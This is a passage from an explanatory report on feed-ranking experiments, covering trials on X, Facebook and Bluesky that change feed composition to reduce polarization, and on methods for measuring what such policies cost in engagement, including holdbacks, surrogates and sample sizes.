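Other patterns appear only in the supplement. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the new feeds began, the fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from changes to X. News knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who were not Democrats, while the change for Democrats was not significant. The drop comes from one of many subgroup comparisons and could be due to chance, but a public broadcaster should check for a similar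 drop before copying any of these policies.

Even Add News, which was meant to inform people, did not raise scores on the news quiz. People taking the quiz judged whether five recent headlines were true, so someone could have learned a lot about the rent bill without scoring any better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about justifying a balanced feed on the grounds that it will inform people.

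The measured effects are probably too small because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place. The trial altered only a few minutes of reading a day.

### Moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reranked hostile posts in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, whereas most of the policies added something good to the feed. They also used a browser extension, which sent X's posts to a server for scoring and moved those expressing partisan animosity up for some participants and down for others. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, and the researchers did not delete any posts.

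After ten days, people whose feeds had ranked hostile posts lower were less polarized. Stray and colleagues put the effect at 2.1 points on the 100-point scale, somewhat more than the 1.5 points in their own study. It was also about twice what Levy found among people who subscribed to opposing news outlets. Ten days is too short to tell whether the effect would last.

The experiment set no target for the mix, so its results don't show what share of hostile posts is low enough. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, promoting constructive posts alone had no clear effect on polarization, but combining it with demoting hostile posts did. Together, the two trials suggest that a ceiling on hostile posts is at least as promising as a minimum share of bridging posts, though no trial has compared the two directly.

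The guide *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains that researchers outside a platform have less and less access to its inventory, the full set of posts it considers showing to a user. An extension that only reorders posts is therefore limited to the ones that reach it, as is a platform's own final stage.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, made a cruder comparison, between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to one of the two for seven weeks. The study had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia.

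People who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one used the platform more, and their political opinions became more conservative. The shift was clearest in their political priorities, their views of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and their opinions on the war in Ukraine, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). People who switched in the opposite direction showed no comparable change. Stray and colleagues point out that affective polarization did not change in either group.

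Neither feed had a composition goal, so the experiment can't show whether a balanced feed would work, but it does affect how to interpret other experiments. If a feed's influence lasts after the feed is removed, perhaps because people keep following accounts they found through it, a test on existing users can find no effect even though the old feed shaped their views. The Facebook trial by Nyhan and colleagues, which reduced posts from like-minded sources, may have had this problem. A platform that tests a viewpoint goal should therefore include new users, whose opinions its old algorithm has not yet influenced.

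The ordinary feed can also change during a trial. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticizes an earlier experiment on Facebook's news feed for drawing conclusions that did not account for such changes. Around the 2020 election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Trials that use a browser extension have the same weakness, because the control group gets whatever feed the platform is running that week.

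### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network with open-source code, lets outsiders build complete feeds for its users. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, used this to control every feed in their experiment. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and assigned each of them one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election:

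- An engagement feed showed the posts each user was most likely to react to.
- A chronological feed showed recent posts, drawn from everything people were publishing on Bluesky.
- A "diversified extremity" feed began with predicted engagement, then lowered political posts that were toxic or came from very frequent posters and raised constructive ones. A frequent poster was anyone who published more than five posts in 24 hours, roughly the top 1%.

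The name of the last feed is misleading about viewpoint balance. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the algorithm did not select for a range of political views. It also quotes Brady as saying that the team made no top-down decision about content, which is hard to reconcile with the published formula, because the formula penalises toxic posts directly. The feed's lower toxicity is therefore partly a result of its design, and not only a side effect of quieting the loudest users.

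After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that engagement-feed users also came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

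Brady and colleagues found no significant differences between the diversified and engagement feeds in how extreme people's views were on six issues, including abortion and immigration. The diversified feed did give people a more accurate picture of their network in one respect. Users of the engagement feed underestimated how acceptable others found toxic political posts, and users of the diversified feed gave estimates about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale. This could have a drawback, since someone who learns that others tolerate insults may feel freer to post them.

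The diversified feed also missed its goal of showing more constructive posts. It contained slightly fewer than the engagement feed, even though the formula raised them. Frequent posters write more toxic posts than other people but also more constructive ones, so lowering their posts removed some constructive posts too. About a tenth of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed amplified.

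Differences in policy may explain why enjoyment rose in the Bluesky trial but people's experiences worsened in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The Bluesky feed mostly removed hostile posts. The most similar policy in the Challenge, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", did not clearly worsen people's experiences, and the clear losses came from policies that inserted news or political surprises. The comparison feeds also differed. Brady and colleagues built their own engagement feed, which is easier to improve on than one that a large company has tuned for years.

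The experiment is weak evidence about whether people would keep using the new feed. The number of logins was about the same for all three feeds, but participants were required to log in twice a day, react or post at least three times a week and keep the assigned feed as their default. Of the 1,834 people who ever opened their feed, 80% met the conditions for the analysis. Bluesky's users also lean left, and daily activity on the network grew more than tenfold around the time of the study, so the results may not carry over to a large and settled platform.

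### When everyone's feed changes

Each of these trials changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most, while the people they followed kept their old feeds. If Martin alone gets a calmer feed, his friends still post what their own feeds reward, but if everyone gets one, his friends may post differently and he will see those posts. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger when everyone's feed changes, citing evidence that less polarized people like and share less polarizing posts.

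How creators would respond is a larger unknown. No politician or newspaper could have noticed the effect of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge on their audience figures. If X adopted Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic for everyone, angry politicians would lose reach and have a reason to change. Stray and colleagues hope that politicians and journalists would become more constructive, but creators could also learn to raise their scores without doing so. The personal-story rating makes up a sixth of the bridging average, so an invented story that raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.13 to a post's score, almost as much as the 0.15 gained by cutting the toxicity rating from 0.3 to zero.

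Policies that add posts would also redistribute attention on a scale that no small trial can reproduce. Suppose a platform has 100 million daily users who see 100 posts each. If Add News filled 15% of every feed, its 95 outlets would share 1.5 billion views a day, nearly 16 million each. Outlets just outside the list would try hard to get in, and those on it might write more for the system that matches articles to users. Diverse Approval could take attention away from people who write about politics without trying to please both sides. Their posts would disappear from most feeds, and some of these writers would probably leave the platform and take their followers with them.

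Running a small trial for longer would not show how creators respond to a new algorithm. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust in about three months, so their trial probably captured the lasting effect. That may be true of readers, but the trial was too small to give creators a reason to change what they post.

A platform could learn more by changing the feed for a whole country, or for groups of people who mostly follow one another, along with the creators they follow. This is similar to splitting the catalogue as well as the users. With twenty groups instead of nine thousand individuals, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would almost certainly be too small to detect, so such a trial is better suited to measuring what creators post than how people feel.

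Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose prosocial feeds or make their own. It could provide the first evidence of how creators respond to such feeds, but only if enough people choose the same feed to make writing for it worthwhile.

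## Measuring what the policy costs in engagement

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, one policy appeared to reduce the time people spent on Facebook and increase it on X. A designer therefore can't rely on another platform's result and has to measure how much a composition goal reduces engagement on their own. This is difficult because the reduction is often a fraction of a percent and can take months to reach its full size.

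### Setting a limit before the test

The team should first choose one main outcome and write down how large a loss it will accept. Suppose the team behind Martin's app plans a quota for posts on unfamiliar subjects. It chooses the number of people who open the app on an average day in the fourth month, and accepts a loss of up to 0.2%. If it chose the outcome after seeing the results, it could search dozens of measures for one that showed no loss.

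A loss that is not statistically significant may still be real, because a small test can miss a large effect. The team should therefore approve the quota only if the whole confidence interval lies above the limit of −0.2%. An interval from −0.30% to +0.20% would be inconclusive. Kuaishou's test of ConAlign, whose watch-time interval ran from −0.06% to +0.20%, would pass even with a limit of −0.1%.

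The team then tests several quotas at once, assigning users to them at random. The results below are invented.

| Quota | Unfamiliar share of exposure | Change in daily users | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | – | – |
| 5% | 5% | −0.02% | −0.10% to +0.06% |
| 10% | 9% | −0.08% | −0.16% to 0.00% |
| 20% | 17% | −0.50% | −0.58% to −0.42% |

Exposure falls short of the larger quotas because some people leave before they reach the unfamiliar posts. The 10% quota is the largest that meets the limit.

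The slope of the change in daily users, plotted against the share of exposure, is a measured version of the shadow price. Each extra percentage point of exposure reduces daily users by 0.015% between 5% and 9% of exposure, and by about 0.05% between 9% and 17%. Doubling the quota from 10% to 20% makes the loss about six times as large.

### Policies that improve both measures

Suppose the team now improves its retrieval system, so that the quota draws on better astronomy videos. Exposure stays at 9%, and daily users rise by 0.05%. The new version keeps more daily users than the old 10% quota at the same exposure. It also beats the old 5% quota and no quota on both exposure and daily users.

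A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no available policy does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The app was not on the frontier before the improvement, so it could increase both its unfamiliar content and its number of users. The 20% quota may still be on the frontier, because no other version provides as much unfamiliar content.

*Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (2023) suggests sketching the frontier as an ellipse, which is exact if the effects of the possible changes on the two measures have a joint normal distribution. An ellipse is flat at its highest point, so a platform already at maximum engagement would lose very little from a small change in the mix, and doubling the change would roughly quadruple the loss. But real users' engagement may not follow a smooth curve, as the threshold in Schnabel and colleagues' film study suggests.

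Some evidence suggests that large platforms can increase both engagement and diversity. In a Netflix experiment described in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), better recommendations moved viewing away from the most popular titles and raised engagement. The gains held steady or grew during the experiment. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of Netflix viewers to estimate the effects of simpler recommenders. Matrix factorization, an older method, would reduce engagement by 4%, and recommending popular titles would reduce it by 12%. Both would also make viewing less diverse.

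These studies measure diversity across the whole audience. Viewing can spread over more titles while each person watches a narrower range, so the results don't show that Martin's feed could be made more varied without reducing his engagement. Netflix also got its gains from a better recommender, without imposing a composition target.

Pinterest came closer to testing a composition goal when it redesigned part of its service to show a more balanced range of skin tones. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) reports that engagement with previously underrepresented content rose by 15% in a six-country test, with no effect on overall activity. Skin tone is a favourable case, though, because a platform can vary it without changing the subject a user came for.

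### When early results mislead

Most platform tests last no more than a few weeks, so the team needs to know how often long-run effects go in the opposite direction from early results. The industry experts in the August 2026 review by Sigerson and colleagues largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. Netflix would have made the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Researchers at Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

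This evidence is somewhat selective, because companies usually stop a test early if the effect is very large. The review also lists exceptions, which mostly involve pricing, aggressive charging in games and, most important here, the quality or relevance of content.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered after three months and was above the comparison group's |
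| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking, including one against clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining their searches | They came back less often |

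According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the YouTube figures come from a quotation in a 2017 book, and the Facebook figures come from internal documents and another book. These two cases are useful examples of possible outcomes, but poor evidence of how common those outcomes are.

The effects of composition goals probably keep their direction over time more often than they reverse. The effects of YouTube's more varied home page and of hiding part of a catalogue, both described earlier, grew without changing direction. None of the reversals in the review came from a composition goal.

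How closely a goal resembles the exceptions depends on what it adds or removes. A limit on clickbait resembles YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, so an early loss of engagement could well disappear. A quota that fills Martin's feed with weak astronomy videos is more like Bing's experiment. He might at first scroll further to find football videos, which would look like higher engagement, and then open the app less often.

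If YouTube had applied a 0.2% limit on lost watch time at three weeks, it would have ended its demotion before the benefits appeared. The team can avoid this by using a looser limit, perhaps 1%, to decide whether to stop early, and applying the 0.2% limit in the fourth month. But an early loss may not go away.

### Holdbacks and surrogates

A holdback is a group of users whom the platform keeps on the old system after everyone else has moved to the new one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically run holdbacks for 6 to 12 months, compared with one or two weeks for the test that decides a launch. Some last much longer. Twitter began keeping a group on a chronological feed in 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

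The holdback group should differ from other users only in the composition rule. If it also misses a year of improvements to search and loading speed, the comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes. The team should assign people before they next open the app, because a test that enrols only people who visit will have too many heavy users. If the quota is for new items, the team needs to split the catalogue as well as the users, as described earlier.

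While the holdback runs, the team can use a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts the long-term outcome. Sigerson and colleagues report that the simplest surrogate is often hard to beat. For the effect on daily users in six months, for example, it is the current effect multiplied by a conversion factor. With the one-month half-life described earlier, a two-week test captures about 28% of the final effect, so an early loss of 0.05% would become about 0.18%. To support a long-run limit of 0.2%, the two-week test would have to rule out a loss of 0.056%, which takes about thirteen times as many users as ruling out 0.2%.

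The conversion factor has to come from past experiments of the same kind, since one learned from notifications could be badly wrong for ranking. For a team working on variety, the number of topics people click on may be a poor surrogate. Spotify users with more diverse listening are less likely to leave, but they may also differ in other ways, such as having more free time. Getting a user to click on more topics therefore won't necessarily make that user more likely to stay.

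A poor surrogate can also make a good policy look bad. In *Impatient Bandits* (2025), Spotify tested podcast recommendations chosen for the listening they were likely to produce over 60 days. Per recommendation shown, people listened on 7% more days over that period and for more than 10% more minutes. They discovered slightly fewer shows at first, so a team that judged the system by early discoveries might have rejected it.

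### How many users a test needs

To compare two equal groups, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a team needs

users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ (change to detect)²

Suppose half of all users are active on a given day. The variance of this yes-or-no measure is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Google's persona system increased active users by 0.03%, which here means a rise from 50% to 50.015%. Detecting that rise from one day's data would take about 174 million users in each group.

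Two steps make the test more practical. The first is to average each person's activity over 28 days. If the correlation between a person's activity on any two days is 0.4, averaging reduces the variance to 42% of its single-day value. The second is to adjust for each person's activity in the month before the test. If activity in the two months has a correlation of 0.9, the adjustment removes 81% of the remaining variance.

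| Method | Users per group to detect 0.03% | Users per group to detect 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| One day of data | 174 million | 1.7 million |
| Average over 28 days | 73 million | 730,000 |
| Average, adjusted for past activity | 14 million | 140,000 |

The hypothetical quota test above would need about a million users in each group to get its intervals of ±0.08 points. A holdback that the platform compares with a much larger group needs only half as many users as the table lists, or about 7 million to detect a 0.03% change. A newspaper app that splits 200,000 readers into two groups can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 0.35%, even with both adjustments. Its editors would have to accept a looser limit or admit that they don't know how much the policy reduces engagement.

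Satisfaction is harder to measure because few people answer surveys. Detecting a change of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 answers in each group, so if 2% of people respond, the platform has to ask about 2 million people per group. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes have effects too small for such surveys to detect reliably, and quote a Facebook document describing the company's measures of sentiment as "often too noisy" to guide everyday decisions. An unchanged satisfaction score is therefore weak evidence that users don't mind a new mix.

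### Evidence that variety costs engagement

The best-known evidence of a conflict comes from Spotify. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed a two-week experiment from 2019 with 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Each saw a row of ten podcasts. For some, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music listening. The others saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

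People with personalised rows played 28.90% more podcasts. Among those who played at least one, the variety of categories each person heard, measured by entropy, was 11.51% lower. Differences between people's listening grew by 5.96%.

These figures don't show how much engagement a feed would lose by adding variety. The popular shows were more varied but also matched each listener less well, and Holtz and colleagues did not test a row that was both personalised and varied. Personalisation also brought in people who would otherwise have played nothing, which makes the two groups of listeners hard to compare. They tried to correct for this by estimating the effect on people who would have listened either way, and variety still fell. But these people also played slightly fewer podcasts, which leaves less room for variety.

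In a smaller study, *WATCHLENS*, Kim and Lee (2026) varied the mix more directly. They had 30 students use a short-video site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The home feed always mixed five categories equally. The list beside each playing video showed either videos from the same category or an equal mix of all five. Each student had each type of list for two days, and half the students had them in the opposite order.

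| Median per student | Same category | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds on each video page | 44.8 | 34.0 |
| Seconds of viewing per session | 1,078.5 | 700.2 |
| Videos per session | 25 | 23 |

Sessions were 54% longer with similar videos than with the mixed list, but contained only two more videos. Students who got the mixed list went back to the home feed after 30.7% of videos, compared with 24.6% for those who got similar videos. The two groups left the site at about the same rate, 3.0% with the mixed list and 2.5% with similar videos. So the mixed list seems to have interrupted students' viewing without making them leave the site.

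The experiment is reasonable evidence that someone who has just picked a football video often wants another one. But it gives little indication of how much a modest quota would reduce engagement, because four-fifths of the mixed list came from other categories. The students had also agreed to use the site every day, so Kim and Lee could not measure whether a varied feed makes people more likely to return.

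*Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a small trial in which users could switch between ordinary and more varied recommendations. The click rate was 65.37% with the ordinary recommendations and 62.07% with the more varied ones. Users chose when to switch, so their mood may have differed between the two. All three studies suggest that variety can reduce immediate engagement, but none measured the effects of a composition goal over several months.

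### What a simulation can add

De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users whose opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved a little towards whatever they saw:

new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × recommendation

In De Pasquale and colleagues' simulation, α sets how strongly recommendations influence people. Apart from a chosen share of random content, the recommender showed content with an opinion value of 1 to anyone whose own opinion was above 0.5, and content with a value of 0 to everyone else. As the random share rose, both polarization and engagement fell. But the model assumes that people engage more with content that matches their opinions, so random content was bound to reduce engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that real people also engage with things that offend them. A platform therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how much engagement it would lose.

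Their example about creators is more useful. Two groups of 100 users prefer Creator 1, a group of 10 prefers Creator 2, and hardly anyone likes Creator 3. A creator who gets less than about 10% of all exposure will probably leave, and sorting by relevance gives Creator 2 less than 5%. Once Creator 2 leaves, the value of the small group's recommendations falls from 0.9 to 0.2 per person.

A guaranteed minimum exposure of 15% for every creator would keep Creator 2, but it would also show Creator 3's work to people who don't want it. The recommendations would be worth about 150 in total, compared with 182 if there were no guarantee and the two creators left. Guaranteeing exposure only to Creator 2 would give about 178, which is still less than 182. But if the small group had 20 members instead of 10, the same guarantee would give about 191, compared with 184 if Creator 2 left.

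The example doesn't show whether a real platform would gain or lose engagement, but it does give platforms a reason to measure, before a launch, how close the creators valued by small groups are to leaving. In this model, a guarantee recovers the engagement it gives up only when a small boost is enough to keep those creators.

### Inserted videos that changed the rest of the feed

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps tried to persuade its users to go to sleep. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised these clips' scores for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one clip had appeared. The average user received about 400 videos a day, so the app changed at most one video in 400.

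The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use remained 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

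Luo and colleagues think that some viewers liked celebrity content more than the recommender had predicted, and that their reactions to the clips changed what it showed them afterwards. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations about games rose by 3.9% and anime by 2.5%, while current affairs fell by 1.3% and books by 2.4%. The categories that gained most tended to be those the recommender had already been showing to fans of celebrity content. Live-stream viewing, which this recommender doesn't control, did not change.

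Because the app assigned users at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker. Celebrity content gained only 0.6% in those eight weeks, much less than games. People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations matched their tastes better or that they liked the app more. The true effect may be larger than the estimate, because both groups shared a recommender that learned from the campaign.

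Any post that a composition goal inserts could have similar side effects. Suppose the quota adds a video of a rocket exploding to Martin's feed and he watches it to the end. The recommender might treat this as a sign of interest in astronomy, or it might treat it as a sign of interest in explosions and fill the rest of his feed with car crashes, while still meeting the quota.

The team should therefore also measure engagement with posts outside the quota, and keep measuring for several weeks after the insertions stop. It can also separate the effect of the posts from the effect of retraining, as Facebook Watch did when it tested exploratory videos. The team should also measure directly whether the policy achieves its purpose, because the sleep campaign would have passed a test that measured only lost engagement.

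### What to report

A small average loss can come from a large loss among a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Before the test, the team should name the groups it will examine, because if it searches through fifty groups, it will usually find one that seems to have suffered.

| What to report | How to measure it | Warning sign |
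|---|---|---|
| Composition | Position-weighted exposure for each user, inside and outside the quota | The rest of the feed narrows as the quota grows |
| Engagement | Clicks and watch time at each strength, with confidence intervals | The interval includes losses beyond the agreed limit |
| Satisfaction | Survey answers from a random sample, with the response rate | Watch time rises while ratings fall |
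| Retention | Daily users in the holdback and in the new feed, month by month | The gap is still growing when the test ends |
| Subgroups | The same outcomes for new users, heavy users and people with narrow histories | Most of the loss falls on one group |
| Creators | Exposure, uploads and departures, for large and small creators | Valued small creators leave, or copies fill the quota |
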